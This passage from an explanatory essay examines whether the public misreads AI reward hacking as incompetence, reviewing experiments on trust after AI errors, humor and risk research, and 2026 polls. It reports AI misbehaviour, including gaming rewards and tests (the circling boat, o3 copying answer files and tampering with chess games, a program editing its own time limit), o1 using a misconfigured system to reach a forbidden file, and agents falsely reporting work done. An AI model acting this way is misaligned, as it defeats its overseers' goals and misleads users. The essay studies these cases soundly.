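In a second step, participants predicted the agent's performance on one problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and then revised their prediction. A failure on an easy problem lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more than a failure on a hard one did. The Dreyfuss and Raux estimates imply a modest difference of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 13 points between easy and hard successes. A story about a boat that cannot finish a race reports a failure, so it depends on the smaller of these effects.

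### Absurd errors and sensible ones

The difference was much larger in a test with a real product, Dewey, a chatbot on a website founded by the economist Emily Oster, ParentData.org. Dewey picks the best match for the user's question from a stock of answers that people have checked. When it goes wrong, it gives a good answer to a different question.

Dreyfuss and Raux searched real conversations for pairs of errors that parents rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Neither advice on where in the car to install the seat nor advice on brands of baby food would help, but a person might have misheard the question as one about installation, while hardly anyone would make the baby food error.

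The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful chatbot answers followed by two useless ones. About half saw the more reasonable version of each error, and the rest saw the less reasonable version. Expectations of the chatbot's accuracy fell in both groups, but the fall was 80 percent larger among parents who saw the less reasonable errors, and their fall in trust was 75 percent larger. At the end, 39 percent of these parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the other group. Only 1.3 percent of the parents who saw the less reasonable errors and 3.3 percent of the others went on to use the chatbot.

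This experiment comes closer to reward hacking than the mathematics problems do. Raux explained in the interview that chatbots go by the wording of a question, "which is a proxy for meaning, but not meaning itself". An answer about baby food had the highest matching score but was useless to the parent. However, Dewey was not exploiting a loophole, and the participants never saw a matching score. Dewey also had a real weakness for a system that answers questions, since it could not tell a question about car seats from one about food.

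It is less clear that the parents were wrong to react as they did. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so an absurd error is weak evidence about its overall quality. That is true of Dewey, but chatbots that make absurd errors may still be worse in general than those that make sensible ones. A parent who knew nothing else about Dewey could reasonably have trusted it less after seeing the baby food error.

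### One scale for everything

Human projection can also make people trust an AI too much. An observer who assumes that each agent has a single level of ability will conclude that an AI that beats people at one kind of task is better than them at every kind. Dreyfuss and Raux proved that, in their model, someone who projects fully ends up using an AI for both of two kinds of task or for neither, even when using it for only one would be best.

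They tested this with two sets of problems. People solved 78 percent of the grade-school set and 23 percent of the high-school set, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. The best plan was therefore to give the grade-school set to people and the high-school set to the AI. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time, saw each result, and then made a final choice for both sets.

Some participants worked with an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and whose behavior the researchers described in the active voice. Others worked with the same AI presented as a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34 percent handed the AI everything, compared with 15 percent in the black box group. The share who made the best choice was 55 percent with Morgan and 73 percent with the black box.

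These groups had only 59 and 58 people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but participants did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute that lack of improvement to participants misjudging which problems people found hard. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in over-adoption remained when the researchers adjusted for this.

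A single scale of ability describes reward hacking poorly. Someone who judges an AI only by its ability doesn't separately consider whether it had the right target, so they treat a badly chosen target as a sign of low ability.

### The same failure, calculated twice

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the cause of a failure. Suppose that an AI is equally likely to be able or weak, and that it then fails at an easy task. An able system fails at this task 2 percent of the time and a weak one 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence,

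probability that it is able = (0.5 × 0.02) ÷ (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.05.

One failure has cut the chance that the system is able from 50 percent to about 5. This inference is sound if the failure came from a lack of ability. But if the designers instead rewarded the wrong thing, and able and weak systems are equally likely to pursue it, both fail at the same rate and the probability stays at 50 percent.

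The answer depends on the ratio between the two failure rates, as a few more cases show.

| Why the system failed | Able system fails | Weak system fails | Chance it is able, after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability, easy task | 2% | 40% | 5% |
| Lack of ability, hard task | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Wrong target, equally easy for both to reach | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong target that takes skill to reach | 60% | 30% | 67% |

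Someone who reads a reward hack as incompetence is applying the first row to an event that belongs in the third or fourth. The fourth row applies when only a capable system would find the exploit. For example, EleutherAI's researchers found that Llama models were much worse than Qwen models at spotting loopholes. An exploit of this kind should raise an observer's estimate of the system's ability.

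In real cases, an observer isn't told why a system failed and has to allow for more than one cause. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the designers rewarded the wrong thing, in which case any system would produce the strange result. Otherwise, the failure rates are those in the first row. The chance that the system is able is then about 20 percent, four times the figure when the observer ignores this possibility. If the chance that the designers rewarded the wrong thing is one in two, the figure rises to 42 percent. The inference from failure to inability therefore weakens a great deal even when the observer isn't sure that the target was wrong.

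The right answer is not 50 percent for every hack. When o3 tampered with chess games it could not win fairly, an observer had to calculate its skill at chess and its skill at tampering separately.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection an error. Most users know very little about how an AI works, so human difficulty is a natural place to start. An observer who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid some false conclusions, but might take much longer to learn anything. The same reasoning applies to someone who has seen only a clip of the burning boat. With no score on the screen and no account of the training, lack of skill is the most likely explanation. This reasoning is weaker for a reader who has also learned that the boat outscored human players.

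Judging an AI system as if it were a person does not always make it look incompetent. If a person had circled in the lagoon and beaten everybody's score, other players would probably have said that he had found a trick. People know about athletes who play to the rules and pupils who study only for the test. Judged as a human player, the boat looks inept only if the observer assumes that it was trying to race, and knowing the score undermines that assumption. A language model that copies an answer file resembles a human cheat, and journalists have used the word "cheat" for it.

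### An experiment that found no clear effect

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected errors on easy tasks to reduce people's reliance on AI more than errors on hard ones. They based this on the work of Dreyfuss and Raux and on an earlier study by Andrea Papenmeier and others, in which people thought a model was less accurate when its errors fell on tasks described as easy. Their own results did not support this expectation.

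In one experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. For some participants, the tool failed on the simplest diagrams, which a person could draw quickly, and for others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, knowing that each success would earn them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

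More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The kind of error made little difference. Participants who had seen easy failures bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen hard failures bid 25, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.161). The researchers had planned the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they could have missed a smaller effect.

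One possible reason for the different results is that Anthis and colleagues measured what people would pay, while the mathematics experiment measured what they believed. The participants also answered survey questions before and after the task, such as whether AI makes them more productive. Easy failures lowered the opinions they reported more than hard ones did (p = 0.036). The evidence is not strong, because the test was one-sided and a two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.07. But the questions were about AI in general rather than the diagram tool, and general opinions of AI are also what a news story is likely to change.

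The choice of measure cannot be the whole explanation, since the parents in the Dewey experiment changed their behavior as well as their beliefs. The amount of evidence may matter more. Participants in the mathematics experiment saw one result and had to guess what it meant for a different problem. Those in the diagram experiment saw ten results and a summary with the error rate, then bid on more diagrams of the same type. They had less need to infer the tool's general ability because they had watched it do nearly the same job.

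People could also learn the pattern. Someone who saw the tool fail at simple diagrams and succeed at complex ones might bid low on the simple ones and high on the complex ones, and the average bid would hide the difference. Similarly, Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI whose strengths and weaknesses differ from a human's, as long as they can see where those lie. People readily use calculators, which can't hold a conversation but are far better than people at arithmetic.

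Experience with AI may matter too. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures bid less than those who saw five hard ones. The difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the comparison was unplanned. If the result replicates, human projection is strongest in people who know least about AI, who are also the least likely to have heard of reward hacking.

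A member of the public who sees one clip of a strange failure is much like the participants who saw one mathematics problem, while a programmer who uses a coding agent every day is more like those who watched ten diagrams. The results are compatible if the habit fades with experience, but nobody has tested that by varying the number of examples within one experiment.

### Visible errors and invisible records

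Older research suggests that a good record does not protect a machine from the effect of a visible error. In the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants had to forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done on their course. They could earn a bonus based on either a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. The model was more accurate in every study, and in one of the two forecasting tasks people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

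Participants who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not. In three of the four studies that tested this, the drop was clear even among people who had watched the model beat the human. Seeing a person's errors did not make participants less likely to choose that person. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

The finding suggests that a reader may accept that the boat outscored human players and still think less of it because of the fire. But the statistical model made real errors at the task it had been given, so the study does not show what people would have thought of a model that perfectly forecast the wrong thing.

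People are still reluctant to accept a machine's help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with a sample from the United States Military Academy at West Point, on tasks easy enough for participants to check the answer by eye. The public rejected correct advice at a rate of 45.1 percent, and the West Point sample at 44.4 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The analysis counts any rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion, so it does not isolate the effect of seeing the machine make an error.

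A bad impression from one answer may not spread to other questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of whether people revised their view of a language model, using questions from 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and then gave a new estimate. For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their estimates at all.

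The researchers then trained a program to predict when people would revise their estimate of how well a model would do on one question after seeing its answer to another. On average, it gave a probability of 0.46 that someone would revise their estimate after a wrong answer, and 0.32 after a right one. For example, it predicted that seeing a model answer a simple question about color correctly would barely raise people's expectations of it on a hard chemistry question, but seeing it get the color wrong would probably lower them.

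If, as these results suggest, people seldom carry a conclusion from one kind of task to another, the burning boat may lower their opinion of game-playing programs without changing their view of an AI that writes software. However, a failure at something very basic seems to affect how people judge a wider range of tasks, and the boat's failure was basic. People in Vafa and colleagues' study also expected too much of the largest models on other questions after seeing them answer correctly, which did the most harm where mistakes had serious consequences. The study therefore does not support the idea that people generally underrate AI.

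### Wrong aims that look like clumsiness

Unlike these experiments, a study of robots separates failures of aim from failures of skill, using the psychologist James Reason's distinction between types of human error. In a slip, the plan is right but the execution goes wrong, as when someone reaches for a cup and knocks it over. In a lapse, the person starts with the right plan but forgets it, as when someone walks into a room and can't remember why. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, however well the person carries it out.

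A reward hack is most like a mistake in Reason's sense, because the system does the wrong thing and may do it well. But in Reason's account the person acting makes the error, whereas the boat's course was right for the score and the error was in what OpenAI's researchers had chosen to reward.

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the trash. A hidden operator controlled the arm to make it fail in particular ways. Before and after the first video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (complete confidence in the coin) to +5 (complete confidence in the robot).

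| What the robot did | Type of failure | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | Slip | −3.40 |
| Reached for the bottle and froze | Lapse | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | Mistake | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | Mistake | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | Mistake | +0.19 |

After their first video, participants also answered questions about what had happened, including whether the robot had difficulty physically moving the bottle, which the researchers treated as the sign of a slip. For 29 percent of participants, the answer did not fit the video, mostly because people said yes after seeing a lapse, in which the robot froze, or a mistake, in which it smoothly picked up the wrong object.

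This is the closest experimental analogue to reading a wrong aim as clumsiness, but it is weak evidence because the question was ambiguous. In the videos that ended in failure, the bottle stayed on the table, so a participant who said the robot had difficulty moving it could have meant only that the robot had not moved it. The 29 percent also covers participants who saw a video in which the robot did put the bottle in the trash, in most cases after first failing.

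Of the people who saw the robot throw away the thermos, 42 percent said that it had succeeded, although the bottle was still on the table. They failed to notice that the robot had the wrong aim, rather than mistaking the wrong aim for a lack of skill. The group was small, at about 26 people, and a thermos looks something like a bottle. Still, the result fits hacks that resemble honest work, such as a program that passes its tests by looking up the answers, where the user sees nothing odd.

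The betting results also count against a simple version of the incompetence reading. Mistakes did the least damage to the robot's reputation, so participants seem to have given it credit for moving an object smoothly, even when it was the wrong one. One participant who had seen the stapler distinguished ability from aim without being prompted, writing, "I know it is capable but not sure overall". The differences between the five failures were only weakly significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

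Some participants went further and thought that the robot with the marker had disobeyed, although a person was steering the arm. Violette and colleagues suggest that people may now assume a machine understands spoken instructions, and so suspect its motives when it does something else. If so, the spread of chatbots may be moving people from the incompetence reading toward the rebellion reading.

The thermos result raises the question of which failures the public ever gets to judge. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to list ways in which agents depart from what their users expect, such as exceeding their authority or falsely reporting that a job is done. The list excludes cases in which an agent simply lacked the ability to solve a problem. The study also asked 73 experienced users about these failures, and the ones they rated as most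 severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

Those are users' opinions about what is noticeable, and Mittal and colleagues did not test what users actually overlook. But if the users are right, the strange failures that circulate as stories are a poor sample of the serious ones. A burning boat is very easy to notice, and people who learn about misdirected AI from such cases may expect the next one to be just as obvious.

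### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies showed participants a reward hack. The mathematics problems, diagrams and forecasts involved ordinary errors, Dewey's answers came without a score, and the robot was under human control. To find out whether people read reward hacking as incompetence, researchers would have to show participants a system that did the intended task badly but scored well on its measure, and then ask them what the system could do.

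The boat would be a good subject because researchers could train several versions and know the right answers in advance. One group of participants would see the boat circling in the lagoon, with no score. A second group would see the same clip with the score and be told that no normal race could earn as much. A third would also learn that the boat had been rewarded for points, not for finishing. For comparison, a fourth group would see a boat that had been trained to finish the race but was bad at it, and whose crashes looked equally silly.

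A question such as "How intelligent is this system?" would be too vague to separate the readings. It would be better to ask for predictions that the researchers could check:

- How many points will this boat score in another game on the same course?
- If the designers train it for ten times as long on the same reward, will it finish the race?
- If they reward it for finishing instead, how well will it race?

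The second question is the most useful because more training should help if the boat circles out of incompetence, but the boat should keep circling if it is optimizing its reward. Paying participants for accurate answers, as most of the studies above did, would give them a reason to think about the boat's behavior before laughing at it.

If the first group expected more training to solve the problem and the second did not, the misreading would come mainly from missing information, and a journalist could prevent it by reporting the score. If the second group still expected training to help, missing information would not be the main cause, and the misreading would look more like the algorithm aversion that persisted despite evidence of the model's success. If even the first group suspected that the boat had a goal other than finishing the race, that would be evidence against the claim that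 people misread reward hacking as incompetence.

Another version of the experiment should tell some participants that a person was steering the boat. If they thought the person was trying to score points but the machine had failed, even though both followed the same course and earned the same score, judging machines by human standards could not explain the difference. The experiment should also include a modern case, such as o3 copying an answer file, because people may see the boat's behavior as a mistake and the language model's as cheating.

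The difference between easy and hard failures in the mathematics experiment was about 5 percentage points. If individual answers varied with a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. The four groups that watch the boat would therefore need roughly 1,600 people in total, not many more than Dreyfuss and Raux recruited to predict mathematics scores.

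## Whether comic coverage lowers the sense of danger

A person can underrate a machine's abilities and still fear it, so evidence about how people judge an AI's ability doesn't settle whether funny stories about reward hacking make AI seem safer. They could do so because laughter makes a problem seem minor, because a harmless outcome looks like proof of safety, or because people get used to strange behavior after hearing about it often enough. Most of the research on laughter and harmless outcomes comes from health campaigns, workplaces and disasters. The idea that people get used to alarming behavior comes from a 2024 essay about AI and wasn't tested there.

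### Laughing at a problem

According to the benign-violation theory, people find something funny when it seems wrong and acceptable at the same time. McGraw, Warren and Kan (2015), in *Humorous Complaining*, give tickling and play fighting as typical examples, since both are physical attacks that do no harm. Schiro (2016), in *Using Humor to “Sell” Good Life Choices*, a dissertation on advertising, adds a popular video of cats knocking over toddlers, which would stop being funny if the cats hurt the children.

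The CoastRunners boat fits the theory well. It burns, crashes and drives the wrong way, which is nearly everything a boat can do wrong, but this is acceptable because it happens in a video game. The theory may also help explain why so few people joked about the Hugging Face intrusion, which had a victim.

If the theory is right, people laugh at the boat partly because they have already judged it harmless, which it is. Their laughter would then result from low concern rather than cause it. The judgment becomes a problem only if they extend it to the training method behind the boat, because developers also use that method outside games.

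A joke could also lower concern directly. Some evolutionary psychologists think laughter began as a signal that an apparent threat was not real, such as a stick mistaken for a snake. If people still respond to humor this way, they may take a joking tone as a sign that they can stop worrying, whatever the joke is about.

McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach (2015), in *Not a Problem*, looked for this effect in public service announcements about problems such as drunk driving. In their first study, which used matched pairs of humorous and non-humorous announcements, people judged an issue less important to solve after seeing the humorous one. Their second study was done with a non-profit that wanted young adults to know more about sexual health. Its humorous announcements were less effective than a non-humorous version at getting people to search for health information. The second result is more persuasive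 because it measures behavior, and people may say that an issue matters without acting on it.

The paired videos in the first study differed in more than humor. As Schiro describes them, the humorous video about drunk driving compared it to kicking a sleeping grizzly bear, while the non-humorous one showed a mother and child crying as the police told them that the father was dead. In the humorous video about obesity, a French fry discussed junk food, while the other video compared feeding a child junk food to giving the child heroin. Some of the non-humorous videos were upsetting, and that may be why people rated those problems as more important. The jokes may have had little effect on the ratings.

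Schiro, who had worked on the original study, later showed the same videos to new participants and did not get the same result. The table gives average ratings of the problem's seriousness, from 1 to 7, in three of her experiments.

| What Schiro compared | Participants | After the humorous version | After the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous and non-humorous videos on ten topics | 491 | 5.29 | 5.32 |
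| Humorous and serious posters about texting while driving | 235 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| Humorous and uplifting videos on ten topics | 81 | 5.03 | 5.55 |

The first two experiments found essentially no difference. Based on Schiro's figures, the first had a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so it could have missed a small effect. The posters showed a gravestone carved with the driver's last text message, such as "Omg kill me now" or "Be there soon". They were a weaker test because participants rated the humorous ones only 3.23 out of 7 for funniness.

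In the third comparison, people did take the problem less seriously after a humorous video. But with only 81 students, the margin of error was about as large as the difference, and the students did not find the humorous videos clearly funnier than the uplifting ones. When Schiro combined the results of her four experiments, humorous appeals had almost no effect on how serious a problem seemed, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.04, which chance could easily produce.

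Schiro concluded that humor trivializes a message but also makes it more likable, and that these two effects cancel out. In the first experiment, people liked the humorous videos more than the others (5.11 against 4.45), and those who liked a video also tended to take its subject more seriously. After she adjusted for liking, people took the subjects of the humorous videos less seriously than those of the others (5.19 against 5.43).

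That conclusion may be right, but the adjusted figures support it only weakly. A good joke produces liking, so figures that adjust for liking no longer describe what happens to an actual viewer. Schiro also acknowledges that causation could run the other way, because people who already consider a problem minor may find jokes about it funnier.

Other research on health messages gives no simple answer either. Glazer (2004), in *The Effect of Humor on Memory and Reactance in Public Service Announcements*, notes that experts advised against humor in such announcements, although other research found that it increased attention and recall and made messages feel less threatening. A less threatening message can help, because people who feel threatened may resist being told what to do. In *Reactions Differ to Humor and Fear in Anti-alcohol Ads*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism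 and Communications, researcher Moon Lee says humor could be an effective way to reach binge drinkers, as long as it does not make binge drinking seem less risky.

Amusement can also accompany more thought about a danger. According to Advisory Board (2021), the communication researcher Jessica Gall Myrick found that internet memes about COVID-19 seemed to make people less stressed about the pandemic and more inclined to think about it. She suggested that humor might make people feel safe enough to pay attention. A reader who would avoid an article about AI catastrophe might watch the burning boat and learn how a bad reward works.

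The effect of a joke may also change over time. Schiro describes an experiment by Robin Nabi and colleagues in which people heard either stand-up comedy or serious commentary on subjects such as gun control. The two were about equally persuasive at first, but some evidence suggested that the comedy had become more persuasive a week later, perhaps because people remember what a comedian said but forget that they had dismissed it as a joke.

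Research on complaints is a little more relevant to jokes about a company's product. After United Airlines damaged the musician Dave Carroll's guitar and refused to compensate him, he made a comic music video that attracted millions of views and became a public relations disaster for the airline. Bad experiences seem to make better comedy than good ones. In a large set of Yelp reviews, readers had marked 28 percent of one- and two-star reviews as funny at least once, compared with 20 percent of four- and five-star reviews.

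McGraw and colleagues' *Humorous Complaining* found in experiments that funny complaints were more entertaining and better at warning others, but less likely to win compensation or sympathy. A programmer who posts a funny account of a coding agent that faked its tests may therefore reach more people but put less pressure on the developer to fix it. Carroll's video suggests that a very large audience can make up for that reduced pressure.

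The effect of a comic story also depends on what people would have read otherwise. Most of Boing Boing's readers would never have seen Krakovna's list, so their alternative to a funny post about reward hacking was probably no post rather than a serious one. If a comic story raises each reader's concern by half as much as a serious one would, it still adds more concern overall when it reaches more than twice as many people. But if it leaves readers less concerned than before, a larger audience lowers overall concern further.

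None of this research used stories about AI. Viewers of an announcement about drunk driving already know that drunk driving kills people, and that knowledge can limit the effect of a joke. Many people who see the boat have never heard of reward hacking, so the joke may be all they know about it. Humor could therefore have a larger effect than in the health studies. It could also have no effect on their sense of danger, because they don't connect the boat with any danger in the first place.

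### When nothing bad happens

In experiments published in 2008, the risk researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people rated a manager whose project had escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose project had simply succeeded. People who knew about earlier near misses also made riskier choices.

Dillon and Tinsley later found, with Matthew Cronin, that the effect depends on how people interpret a near miss. People who saw it as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The experiments covered hazards such as hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling.

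People who live through a real disaster can make the same mistake. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on Californians after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. Residents who had suffered little damage tended to take this as evidence that later threats would also be limited.

A survey of agriculture students in Ireland suggests that close calls do not always make people complacent. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* reports that 106 of the students had had a close call on a farm in the past year, and that between 78 and 91 percent of those 106, depending on the hazard, saw the risk of injury as high. The survey cannot show that the close calls caused this concern, because students who do more dangerous work will have more close calls and also more reason to worry.

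People may also fail to recognize a near miss. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, only 33 percent of the nurses surveyed correctly identified one, and about half said they rarely or never reported near misses. Newspaper readers are unlikely to do better at recognizing near misses involving software, since even trained staff struggle to recognize them in their own workplace.

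The boat was not strictly a near miss, because nobody would have been hurt even with the worst luck. It was harmless because OpenAI's researchers had trained it in a game, so its harmlessness is not evidence of what an agent trained in the same way would do with something real. Robert Feldt's aircraft-braking programs show this more clearly. They applied an enormous force, which the simulator recorded as zero, and would presumably have torn a real aircraft apart. A reader can take that story as a disaster that did not happen, since it was only a simulation, or as one that would have happened if somebody had trusted the score.

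How much a small accident alarms people also depends on what they think it reveals. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1987 that people treat accidents as signals. A train crash can kill many people without causing much wider alarm because people believe they understand trains, but a small accident in an unfamiliar technology can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Slovic's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody but badly damaged the nuclear industry.

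In Slovic's terms, a reward hack should alarm people if they see AI as unfamiliar and poorly understood. A simple explanation may reassure them. Once a reader learns that the boat was collecting points, or that a program edited its time limit because it had received a timeout error, the behavior looks like an ordinary fault with a known cause. The goblins may have seemed reassuring for the same reason, since OpenAI had traced them to one reward and removed that reward.

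Explaining a fault afterwards is easier than predicting it. OpenAI found the cause of the goblin habit only after it had begun training another model that shared it. The explanation was sound, but it did not show that OpenAI could have foreseen the problem or could foresee the next one.

Safety researchers disagree about how much such warnings can help people prevent accidents. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* contrasts two schools of thought. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in systems with many closely dependent parts, because a small error in one part can spread to the rest. Research on high-reliability organizations suggests that people can avoid accidents if they watch for small errors and respond quickly. On either view, a harmless failure can be informative, and it matters more when the system is connected to others. The boat could affect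 nothing outside its game, whereas the agents in OpenAI's test could reach one another and then the internet.

*Why people matter in 21st century hydrology* gives a rare example of cheerful news coverage of a real danger, the media's portrayal of dangerous temperatures as "beach days" during recent heatwaves in Canada and Britain. It also attributes some complacency about floods to defenses that appear to be working well. Funny stories about AI resemble both examples because the pictures are entertaining and the safeguards seem to have held. But the article does not measure how the beach pictures affected anyone's sense of danger, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

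### Getting used to alarming behavior

In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander argued that people would stop finding any AI behavior frightening once a real AI had done it. He began with Sakana's AI Scientist, which had edited its own time limit, and then discussed OpenAI's o1, code-named Strawberry.

OpenAI tested o1's hacking skills by asking it to get into a protected file. The testers had set up the task badly, so the file was out of reach. The model found a misconfigured part of the computer that it should not have been able to use, and used it to create a new test environment that contained the file. OpenAI called this benign and within the range of what it expected. It also wrote that the behavior reflected elements of power seeking, because the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible.

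Alexander was not very impressed either, because the testers had told an AI to hack, had not told it to leave their own systems alone, and had made those systems easy to get into. But he noticed that there had been a dull explanation every time an AI did something people had once considered a sign of danger.

He compared this with the history of tests for machine intelligence. People had proposed conversation, chess and the correct use of pronouns as proof that a machine could think, and after machines passed each test, they decided the test had not required intelligence. He wrote that people in about 2010 would have called an AI dangerous if it lied to its users, did things its creators had not programmed and did not want, or edited its own code to gain power. By 2024, AI systems had done some version of all of these.

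Comedy plays a small part in Alexander's account. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to break up his marriage. Alexander called this "admittedly very funny" and thought it seemed more like buggy code than a revolt. He then imagined a future in which everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet and hide this from their programmers, and people treat it as a routine matter for the cybersecurity department.

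Alexander worried that if every incident has an innocent explanation, nobody can say in advance which one should count as a warning. He did not claim that people were wrong to lose their fear. He accepted Jimmy Koppel's explanation of the time limit, and he thought it would have been foolish to conclude in the 1960s that ELIZA, a simple chatbot, had solved intelligence. He also did not want people to live in fear because GPT-4 invents references. But he observed that although each advance in AI tends to look like a mere trick on its own, after many of them people seem to keep changing their criteria.

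An invented calculation shows how correct explanations of single incidents can still add up to a mistake. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that developers are losing control of their systems. An incident then occurs that is 1.2 times as likely if they are losing control as if they are not. By Bayes' rule, the estimate should rise only to about 12 percent, so little is lost by ignoring the incident. But ten independent incidents of the same kind multiply the odds by

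1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2,

which raises the estimate to about 41 percent. Someone who dismissed each incident as it came would still be at 10 percent.

Whether the ten incidents are independent matters a great deal, because if they all came from the same flaw in training, together they would be little more informative than one. A list of strange incidents also leaves out the far larger number of runs in which nothing strange happened. A person who has correctly explained away ten stories may therefore have good reason to remain calm, but only after considering them together.

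The events of 2026 do not fit Alexander's prediction very well. Most coverage of the Hugging Face intrusion was alarmed in tone, although Cal Newport's calm reaction resembled what Alexander described. People may get used to small incidents but still react strongly to a larger one or one with a victim. If so, repeated jokes about harmless hacks could dull the response to the next harmless hack without much affecting the response to a crisis.

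### What polls reveal about fear

Three national polls from September 2026 measured how worried Americans were about AI two months after the intrusion. The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarizes the results for the pollsters, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports them for the Associated Press. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) presents the network's own poll. Politico polled more than 2,000 adults, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports the findings for Futurism.

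| Source | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labow | The speed of AI development | 64% said too fast, 8% too slow |
| Ortutay and Sanders | Whether the government should keep AI under human control | About 8 in 10 called this extremely or very important |
| CBS News | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Landymore | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds said at least moderate, 17% almost certain |

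These results show that jokes have not kept the American public calm about AI in general. Concern was also fairly widespread across political groups. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity.

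The polls cannot show whether people would have been even more worried without the jokes. Ortutay and Sanders report that people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or older. Younger people probably see more jokes about AI online, so this is weak evidence against a calming effect, but the two groups differ in many other ways.

In the Politico poll, 26 percent thought that AI leaders were warning about the end of humanity as a marketing stunt, and 22 percent thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. These respondents may still think AI is powerful but distrust the companies that sell it. Landymore's word "terrified" overstates the results, because someone who sees a moderate chance of disaster may not feel much fear from day to day.

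Concern about AI seems to have risen well before the summer of 2026. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 50 percent in 2025. These results can't be combined with the 2026 polls into a single trend because the questions are too different.

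The results from September 2026 are also difficult to attribute to any one event. The Hugging Face intrusion had been in the news since July. Shortly before the Politico results appeared, an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for American AI companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported him. Any effect of April's goblin jokes on public opinion would be very hard to detect after these events.

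The results are weaker evidence of what people think the danger is. Someone can call human control very important without believing that developers are about to lose it, just as most people would call fire safety important without expecting a fire. People who think AI is moving too fast may also be worried about jobs, schools or electricity bills. Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control.

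The people Ortutay and Sanders interviewed had quite different worries. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and also brought up *The Terminator*. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, worried about children and privacy. Kelly Opp, from New Mexico, thought AI could make people lazy but was not bothered by its speed. Three people cannot represent the country, but none of them described a machine that does very well at a badly specified goal.

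The CBS question comes closest to covering loss of control, because it was about models acting on their own. But that could mean a model rebelling or a model pursuing a badly chosen target by means that nobody approved. Models acting on their own was also not the most common worry in the poll.

Someone can therefore be very afraid of AI and still see reward hacking as a joke. A person who expects the danger to come from a machine that hates people will think a boat that drives in circles has nothing to do with it, so the boat won't make that person feel safer. High concern in polls is compatible with this misreading, and may even come from the same films whose picture of AI Janelle Shane was trying to correct in 2019.

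A survey could test this by asking people how AI is most likely to cause serious harm:

- It makes mistakes because it is not good enough at its task.
- People use it to harm others.
- It succeeds at a goal that its makers chose badly.
- It turns against people.

If hardly anyone chose the third answer, the public would be worried about AI without having understood reward hacking. Researchers could also ask respondents whether they had seen the boat or read about the goblins, and check whether those who had were more likely to choose that answer. This could not show that the stories caused the difference, since people who follow AI news differ from those who do not.

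### Experiments with warnings about AI

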